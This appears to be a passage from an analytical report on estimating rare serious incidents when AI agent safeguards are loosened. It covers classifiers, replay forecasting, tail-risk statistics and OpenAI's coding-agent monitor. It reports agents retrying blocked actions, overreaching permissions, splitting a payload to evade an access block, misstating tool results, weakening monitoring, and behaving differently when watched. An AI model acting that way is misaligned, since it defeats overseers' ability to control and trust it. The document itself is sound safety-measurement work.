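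A developer that uses test cases to improve a safeguard can no longer rely on them to measure it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks suggests a real improvement, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them.

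Repeated attempts can also make a clean result look stronger than it is. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on each model's success rate for attacks would be about 0.4%, by the rule of three. But each set of 720 consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If every run of a scenario had the same outcome, each model would have only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

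The risk per session can be higher than the miss rate per action, because the agent tries again after a block. Anthropic instructs it to find a safer route rather than get around the block, but it may not always comply. If it tried three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%.

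More generally, the number of incidents depends on three quantities:

incidents = dangerous attempts × share missed × share of missed attempts that do harm

A test with planted dangerous commands measures only the share that is missed. If auto mode misses 11% of dangerous commands and people miss 86%, auto mode would let through about an eighth as many for the same number of attempts. Agents that run for longer on harder tasks will probably make more attempts, so the company has to measure the number of attempts separately.

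### Near misses and blocked actions

Near misses are events that could have become incidents but were stopped by a safeguard or happened to do no harm. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. None of these would appear in an incident count, though at least one could have been very damaging.

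Near misses give the company many more events to analyse. Suppose the invented service blocks 200 seriously dangerous actions for every serious incident. The company would then have 200 events a month instead of one. Collecting the 18 expected events needed to detect a doubling in the rate would take less than three days instead of 18 months.

This helps only if the ratio of near misses to incidents stays the same after the relaxation. The table compares two ways a relaxation could raise the risk, again with invented figures. It assumes that every dangerous action that gets through causes a serious incident.

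| Per month | Before | More dangerous attempts | Weaker safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts | 201 | 402 | 201 |
| Blocked | 200 | 400 | 198 |
| Serious incidents | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the agent makes twice as many dangerous attempts, blocks double along with incidents, and the company will notice within days. But if the safeguard weakens instead, incidents triple while blocks fall by 1%, and a manager who watched only the blocks might conclude that the agent was behaving slightly better. Many relaxations weaken or replace a safeguard, so the second case will be common.

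Near misses were easier to interpret in the Australian blood donation study because the new rule changed who could give blood, while laboratory tests still checked every donation. Seed and colleagues could therefore use the number of infected donations caught to measure how many arrived, as long as the tests remained about equally sensitive. An AI company is in a similar position if it gives an agent access to more tools but leaves the classifier that checks the agent's actions unchanged.

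When the safeguard itself changes, the company can run the same detector under both settings. For example, it could run the new classifier during manually approved sessions, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything, and compare that count with the classifier's blocks under the new setting. Comparing the classifier's blocks with users' refusals would be much less useful, because people refuse prompts for many reasons besides danger. Anthropic reports that users turn down 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and most of those plans are presumably harmless.

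Most blocked actions may be harmless too. Suppose, for illustration, that one tool call in 10,000 is dangerous. At the error rates from March, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 harmless calls for each dangerous one it encountered, so about 98% of blocks would be mistakes. The same rates cast doubt on the evidence from Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session of 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Mistaken blocks alone could therefore explain Gusto's figure if its sessions are about that long. Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, so its current error rate may be lower.

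The company should therefore have people review a random sample of blocks and grade how much harm each action would have done. These reviewers shouldn't know which setting a block came from. The company can then combine their count with a miss rate from planted tests:

dangerous actions let through = confirmed dangerous blocks × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate)

If reviewers confirm 83 dangerous blocks in a month and the miss rate is 17%, the agent made about 100 dangerous attempts and 17 got through. The 52 real cases give an interval of 8% to 30% for the miss rate, so the number that got through could be from about 7 to 36. More blocks would not narrow this range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the miss rate.

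### Replaying past conversations

A developer can use real conversations, rather than invented dangerous situations, to see what a new model would have done in them. OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a certain user message and discard the rest.
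2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools and encouraging emotional reliance. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers and conversations with file attachments.

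According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, a forecast off by that much would be either 15 or 6.7.

The method also predicted well whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the 92% runs from 64% to almost 100%. The existing tests got six cases wrong, three of them because they found no extremist content from either model and so couldn't predict a change.

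Williams and colleagues finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, but after OpenAI had released the model. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for five of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
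| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay accurately forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor, but its forecast for the browser trick was too low by a factor of 21. Two other poor forecasts concern mental health, so they matter for the relaxation that Sam Altman announced in October 2025. Encouragement of emotional reliance rose to two and a half times its old rate, although replay had forecast a slight fall. A company that relied on these forecasts before loosening a chatbot's mental health safeguards would have been falsely reassured.

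Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the simplest forecast, that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, replay was closer for 8. A company most needs to know about these behaviours, but it can't identify them in advance.

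This comparison makes one of the paper's headline results less impressive. Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. But some behaviours are always hundreds of times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing the old rates.

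Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. They found these differences by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates but often didn't. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the replays used a different system from the live product to generate responses, and they say they have since fixed this.

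#### Replaying a looser configuration

The same procedure could test a relaxation if the company kept the model fixed and changed the constraint. To test a looser refusal policy, for example, the company could replay recent conversations with the new policy and grade the answers. It should also replay them with the old policy and divide one replayed rate by the other, so that any error that changes both rates by the same factor cancels out. Such an error would not cancel out if the company compared a replay with live data.

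A coding agent is harder to replay because its actions on real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. It gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to other services. OpenAI then used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 to simulate the behaviour of GPT-5.5. To check realism, it asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated session 50% of the time. The model chose it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the resources listed above and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them.

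The invented service could start with recorded sessions where the agent stopped to ask for approval. It would let the agent continue each session in the simulated environment, once with an approval step and once with the new classifier, and count the destructive actions in each version. Simulating the approval step would require a realistic model of when users say no, perhaps based on their recorded decisions.

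Replay can't show how people will behave once the constraint is gone. The recorded requests come from users who knew that the agent would stop and ask, so the old sessions can't show whether those users would later give it harder jobs or stop watching it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was adjusting the product during those weeks, for example by updating the model's standing instructions.

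Replay also can't measure behaviours below a certain frequency, which OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. Serious incidents at the invented service occur once in 10 million sessions, so a replay of a million sessions would have about a 10% chance of containing one. For extreme incidents, the chance would be 0.1%. OpenAI therefore recommends using replay alongside tests designed to find rare and severe failures.

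### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the question's elicitation probability. This probability is informative even when no harmful answer appears in testing, because a question with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

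If users ask a million questions, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. But often most of the risk comes from a few unusually dangerous questions, and a larger set of questions is likely to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues try to use a small test set to predict how dangerous the worst question in a much larger set will be.

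They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict maximums such as the highest flood in a century from shorter records. The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous question. In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. The line is

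ln(share above ψ) = a × ψ + b

and the tester estimates a and b from the ten most dangerous questions in the test set. Among n questions, the most dangerous is roughly the one that only a share 1/n would exceed. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives

ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The last step converts this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test questions. Suppose the most dangerous has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth most dangerous has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Their scores are −1.93 and −2.22. About 1 in 1,000 questions is as dangerous as the first, and 1 in 100 as dangerous as the tenth. A line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. (A real fit would use all ten.)

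| Number of questions | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 5% |

If no question in a test had more than a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, the test would predict that a million questions would include at least one that produces a failure in about 5% of attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to a few observations. If the most dangerous test question had a chance of 1 in 2,000, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be 0.6% instead of 2%. At 1 in 500, the forecast would be 6%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which questions happen to be in the test set.

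They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes for this task, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for detecting a doubling of risk. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions.

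The forecasts also assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. This may be reasonable for accidents if the developer samples recent traffic, but it is much less reasonable for attackers, who change their requests when they learn what works. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the number of questions they had tested. A developer whose service handles billions of messages would have to extrapolate much further, and their experiments don't show that the line stays straight that far out.

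A company could use the method to test a looser constraint by asking the model the same questions under the tighter and looser settings and fitting a line for each setting. It could then detect small changes in elicitation probability even if neither setting produced a harmful answer in ordinary testing. But the company first has to measure those probabilities, which can take thousands of answers per question.

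#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The tester creates a version of the model that misbehaves more often, takes samples from it, and corrects for having used the wrong model. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) is the altered model's, each harmful answer receives a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated probability of harm is

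(sum of the weights of the harmful answers) ÷ (number of answers sampled)

Suppose there are only two harmful answers to a question, with these invented probabilities.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Altered model | 20% | 5% |
| Weight | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Expected number in 500 samples from the altered model | 100 | 25 |

The weighted total is 100 × 0.0005 + 25 × 0.0002 = 0.055. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00011, or 1.1 per 10,000, which is the correct rate for the original model. The typical error would be about 8%. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, we would have a 95% chance of seeing no harm, and we would need about 1.4 million answers from it to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

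In practice, the savings are smaller, because it is hard to build an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed about 5% to 10% as many samples as ordinary testing. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When they took only the most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing one wording is therefore a poor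 guide to how the model will respond to thousands of users who word the question differently.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models but outside testers often lack. It also relies on another model to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, not on the long sequences of actions that a coding agent takes.

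Importance sampling can fail without warning. Suppose the original model in the example also gives a third harmful answer once in 1,000 times, but the altered model gives it only once in 10,000. Then 500 samples from the altered model have a 95% chance of not including it. If they don't, the estimate will stay near 1.1 per 10,000 when the true figure is 11.1, and the 125 harmful answers that did appear will make it look precise.

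Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested whether altered models fail in the same ways as the originals. They collected a billion short answers from a small model to measure how often several behaviours occurred and see what each looked like. They tried several ways of producing the rare behaviours more often, including an adaptation of the approach used by Angell and colleagues. None was faithful to the original model while requiring little computation. The methods that required little computation produced unrepresentative examples of the behaviour, and less representative examples led to less accurate probability estimates. The most faithful method was to train the model on genuine examples, but finding those required the extensive sampling that importance sampling is meant to avoid.

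Angell and colleagues used different models and behaviours and found good agreement with ordinary sampling, so these results don't refute theirs. But they could check their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary answers per question. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in such a sample, so the check is weak at the low probabilities where importance sampling is most useful.

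The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that even billions of samples may contain no example of still rarer behaviour. The Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without finding a case. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active 1% of the time, the probability would be 0.01^20, or 10^−40. The independence assumption is crucial, because if the features tended to be active together, the probability could be close to 1%. At the time of the paper, the Center's methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

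### Showing that a substitute predicts serious harm

A substitute is useful only if it changes when serious harm changes. The most direct way to check this is to see whether the substitute and the incident rate moved together after past changes to the service. This is easy for minor incidents, because half a day of data on each side of a change is enough to detect a doubling. For serious incidents, each side would need 18 months of data. Checking a substitute against five successive changes would therefore take six 18-month periods, or nine years, and the model would be very different by then.

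Having many near misses doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the invented service recorded 2,400 near misses and 12 serious incidents in the year before a relaxation, a ratio of 200 to 1. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 115 to 390, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the 12 incidents. To find out whether the relaxation had doubled the share of near misses that end in harm, the company would need at least 18 expected incidents on each side of the comparison, as many as it would need to compare incident rates directly. The company can get a quick answer from near misses only if it assumes that the ratio hasn't changed.

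OpenAI's check on its forecasts is valuable because it used real conversations after release, but it didn't measure harm either. The same kind of grader produced both the forecast and the observed rate. If the grader missed some forms of emotional manipulation, both figures would be too low and the forecast could still look accurate. The grader also had no data on which users became dependent on ChatGPT or came to harm.

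After each serious incident, the company can check whether its planted tests included a similar action, whether anyone had recorded a near miss with the same cause, and whether a replay of earlier sessions would have revealed the problem. If the answer to all three is no, the company has found a gap it can fix. A run of successes is weaker evidence that these substitutes work. If they would have given warning of all of the last five serious incidents, the 95% lower limit on the share they can predict is only 55%, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Those five incidents also happened under the old constraints, and looser ones may cause harm in ways that none of them did.

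## Judging how far a clean record carries over

A company that uses its incident record to predict future harm assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. This means that the system will respond to a given situation as it did before, and that the mix of situations will stay about the same. If the responses or the mix change, predictions based on an accurate record can still be unreliable. Even if neither changes, a clean record supports predictions only over a limited period.

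### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined this limit for software whose failure could kill people in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The most quoted target, for civil aircraft, allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer could conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing, if failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ.

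1. Before the test, the observer treats every value of λ as equally likely. This is a weak prior, a starting belief that contains almost no information.
2. The probability of t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the observer's new belief about λ, which has the density t₀ × e^(−λt₀).
3. For any given λ, the chance of t more hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the new belief gives

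chance of t more clean hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A clean period therefore gives an even chance of another clean period of the same length, and an observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours has to watch a billion clean hours first. (The same belief puts 95% of the probability on rates below 3/t₀, so it agrees with the rule of three.)

At the invented coding-agent service, a year without an extreme incident would give a 50% chance of a second clean year and a 9% chance of ten more. For a 95% chance of one more clean year, the company would need a record of 19 clean years.

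Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about their software. They therefore worked out how confident an observer would have to be before the test. In one of their examples, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the test lasts only a thousand. To put that chance at 50% after the test, the observer must already have put it at 46% beforehand, so the test adds only four percentage points.

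A company might also point to its history of safe relaxations. If n similar projects have all succeeded and an observer started with no idea of the success rate, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five harmless relaxations, the sixth therefore has a one in seven chance of going wrong. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the sixth relaxation resembles the other five, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

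Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a related conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A popular AI service also runs many copies at once, which shortens the wait, but if each session at the invented service lasted half an hour, its customers would still need about 170 years to accumulate 10 billion hours.

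A company also can't solve the problem by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. In a command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. A steady fall in minor incidents at an AI company is similarly poor evidence that the rarest incidents have gone.

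Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. They wrote that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence, and is not the fixed number many readers had taken it to be. Cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the "oracle", the method of deciding whether each output was right, can be trusted.

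### What design evidence can add

If engineers have good reasons for confidence before the test, a clean record can support a much stronger prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start with a probability P that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If it does contain one, each use fails with some unknown probability q. After n clean uses, the chance of m more is

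[P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(n+m)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n]

The engineers have to justify P, but they don't have to guess q, because they calculate the result for every possible q and keep the lowest. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can defend.

If P is 50% and the company wants to predict a period as long as the clean one, the worst q would cause about 0.9 failures per period on average. Such a fault had a 41% chance of causing no failures in the clean period, but would cause failures often enough to be a real threat in the next one. The table gives the worst-case chances from this formula, with the weak prior for comparison.

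| Starting belief | Another clean period of equal length | Ten more clean periods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prior | 50% | 9% |
| 10% chance of no dangerous fault | 48% | 16% |
| 50% chance | 83% | 60% |
| 90% chance | 97% | 93% |

The worst-case chance falls towards P as the prediction covers a longer period, so confidence about the distant future depends almost entirely on the design evidence.

Assuming that faults are severe can lead an assessor to an overly optimistic conclusion. If any fault would make the software fail on nearly every use, a handful of clean uses would be enough to show that it had none. The method therefore searches for the value of q that gives the least favorable result.

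Justifying P is the difficult part. Strigini and Povyakalo have in mind inherently simple software that engineers can inspect in detail or prove correct. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Engineers can't verify the machine-learning parts by conventional methods, but they may be able to verify a separate safety system that only has to bring the car to a stop.

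For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a permission system that gives the agent read-only access to a live database. An engineer could perhaps defend 90% confidence that a small, well-tested permission system has no hole in it, but nobody could seriously defend the same confidence that a large language model will never try to delete something important, whatever the request. Giving the agent write access would remove the only component that justified a high P, so the company couldn't keep using the old P for the looser setting.

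A company can also limit how far ahead it tries to predict. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification this way. Flight tests might cover about a thousand flights, while an aircraft type may make hundreds of millions over its lifetime. The tests can't support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but together with design evidence they might support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six clean months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since formalised this for self-driving cars, using conservative Bayesian inference to set a lower bound on the chance of getting through each period.

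In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) expect companies to deploy before they have enough outcome data, and recommend that they rely on testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and strict monitoring after deployment. Those are sensible conditions for starting, but it is hard to see how anyone would derive a defensible value of P from a good safety culture.

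### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published one of the largest clean records for AI agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews OpenAI staff's sessions with coding agents. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and rates the severity of suspicious cases.

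Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in a session. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming (a model deceiving people to pursue its own aims). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

Suppose the monitor reviewed 20 million trajectories. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of highest-severity behaviour is 3 ÷ 20 million, or about 1 in 6.7 million. This assumes that the monitor recognises every case. If it catches only a fraction s of them, the limit for n trajectories becomes

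3 ÷ (n × s)

| Share of cases the monitor catches | Upper limit on the rate | Cases in the record at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 | 300 |

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic, but it has some evidence about s. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. With 30 such reports (an invented number), the 95% lower limit on s would be about 90%, but only for behaviour that employees notice. None of the reported cases reached the highest level, so they aren't evidence of how well the monitor detects scheming, which by its nature involves concealment. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, although OpenAI says this test is in several respects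 easier than real use.

The monitor and the agents may also have the same blind spots. Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write several versions and comparing their outputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this helped less than expected because some inputs are difficult for everyone, so even versions written independently tend to fail together. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in a million sessions and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions in tests. If the failures were independent, the monitor would miss a dangerous action in one session in 100 million. If the situations that mislead the agent also mislead the monitor half the time, it would miss one in every 2 million sessions.

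The monitor doesn't cover all traffic either. It leaves out less than 0.1%, mainly from bespoke or local setups, which could be up to 20,000 trajectories in this example. That would hardly matter if these trajectories were typical, but such setups may well carry unusual risks.

The moderate alerts amount to about 1 in 20,000 trajectories. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports much higher rates for other agents and users. In a public data set, its judges found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. This gap shows that a very low rate from one company's monitor shouldn't be applied to coding agents in general. It doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are hundreds of times safer, because the two sources define and grade misbehaviour differently.

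The March record also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It describes agents that OpenAI's staff used for ordinary coding between late 2025 and early 2026. The attack came from other models, which were running in a test. A test can give agents different goals and tools, and much stronger reasons to look for a way around a barrier.

The attack is consistent with the March figures, because staff coding sessions may have contained no case of the highest severity. But the limit of 1 in 6.7 million applies only to the kind of session that the monitor sampled, and anyone who read it as a limit for all of OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled.

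### When the model changes

AI companies often replace their models every few months, so a serious-incident record may cover several models. The first part of the carry-over assumption then fails, because a new model can respond differently to the same request. Some kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT became roughly three times as common with GPT-5.4. If the rate of highest-severity behaviour among coding agents could also triple with a new model, OpenAI's limit of 1 in 6.7 million would become 1 in 2.2 million for that model, even with a perfect monitor. Very rare behaviour could also increase by more than that.

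New models can also misbehave in new ways. For example, the browser-as-calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no one could have used earlier models' records, however long, to predict how common it would become.

Small repairs raise the same issue. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in the fix. OpenAI made such a repair after an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting up a suspicious payload so that no single step looked wrong. The company found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop, so a single average over sessions from before and after the rewrite would overstate the current rate.

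### When the relaxation opens new tasks and tools

Loosening a constraint can make the second part of the assumption false even if the model stays the same. The tighter setting prevented some actions, so its record can't show what happens when the agent is free to take them. In the "Access is denied" case, the agent eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. With looser access it would not have hit the error, and we can't tell from the old record what it would have done next.

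Suppose the invented service has a clean record of 30 million sessions under the tighter setting, which puts the upper limit on serious incidents at about one a month. After the relaxation, 10% of sessions involve work that the old setting ruled out, such as changing live databases without approval. In the first month, the service has 10 million sessions and no serious incidents. One million of those sessions are of the new kind, so the upper limit for new work is 3 per million sessions, or three serious incidents a month. That is three times the old limit for the whole service. The limit for new work would be the same if the old record covered 300 million sessions instead of 30 million.

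The share of new work may also grow as users discover what the looser setting allows. If it rises from 10% in the first month to 40% in the sixth, a clean first month is weak evidence that the sixth will be clean too, because the same limit per session would allow 12 serious incidents in the sixth month.

### When models infer that someone is watching

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a better record in testing than in use. Something similar could happen with monitoring. If dangerous behaviour is r times as common when a model believes that nobody is watching, the upper limit for unwatched sessions is

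3 × r ÷ (n × s)

If r were 10 and the monitor were perfect, OpenAI's limit would rise from 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 670,000. Monitoring more sessions increases n but doesn't help estimate r.

Williams and colleagues found that models showed evaluation awareness far more often in traditional evaluations than in real ChatGPT traffic. When conversations were replayed through Deployment Simulation, the rate was close to that of real traffic. This is good evidence that models can often distinguish an ordinary test from real use, which is a reason to prefer records from real or realistic sessions.

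The comparison is much weaker evidence about behaviour. A model may recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway, so r can't be inferred from the recognition rate. A model could also recognise a test without showing any sign a grader could detect. And the comparison covers only chat, so it doesn't show how a coding agent behaves over a long session with access to company systems.

OpenAI's internal record avoids part of this problem because it comes from real work. But according to Tarre, internal coding agents can sometimes read the documentation and code behind OpenAI's safeguards, so an agent could learn that a monitor exists. OpenAI reports no evidence so far of agents scheming or having motives beyond their task. The agent that split up its payload was already trying to hide something, and the monitor caught it. This suggests that current agents are not very good at concealment,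 although a more skilful attempt would be missing from the record.

Mistaken beliefs can also make a model more dangerous in real use than its record suggests. A model that mistakes real systems for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. The Anthropic models that broke into outside systems in 2026, for example, had said that they were in a simulation.

If monitoring stays the same after a relaxation, the company mostly needs to know how its agents behave when monitored, so r matters less. It matters a great deal if the relaxation also reduces monitoring, or if the company uses its internal record to justify releasing the agent to customers whose sessions it can't see. The company can estimate r for common misbehaviour by giving the agent the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring. For the most severe behaviour, it would probably see no cases in either group.

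### What can still be pooled across versions

Much of a clean record may still apply after a change, so discarding all of it every time would be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to reuse part of the record. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous, because they contain fewer hazardous situations. Conservative Bayesian inference then counts 1,000 clean winter scenarios as about 120 clean summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, so even an enormous one would not make up for having no summer record.

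If the same exchange rate applied at the invented service, 30 million clean sessions with an old model would count as 3.6 million with a new one. Adding 10 million clean sessions from the new model would put the upper limit at 1 serious incident in 4.5 million sessions. The limit would be 1 in 3.3 million using the new model's sessions alone, and 1 in 13 million counting all 40 million sessions equally.

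This rate of exchange is only an illustration. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues changed the driving conditions but kept the car's software fixed, and left software updates to future work. More importantly, their method requires confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one, which is what the company is trying to find out after it loosens a constraint. Using the method to show that the looser constraint is safe would therefore be circular. The company could reasonably use it for a model update under unchanged constraints, if tests showed the new model to be at least as safe as the old one.

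Evidence about unchanged components is easier to reuse. If the same permission system guards the same databases, its record of refusing forbidden actions still applies under a new model, as long as the new model doesn't make kinds of requests that the old one never made. Strigini and Povyakalo state that confidence that a component is free of faults carries over to a new use if the component faces the same range of demands and must respond to them in the same way. A more capable agent may well widen that range.

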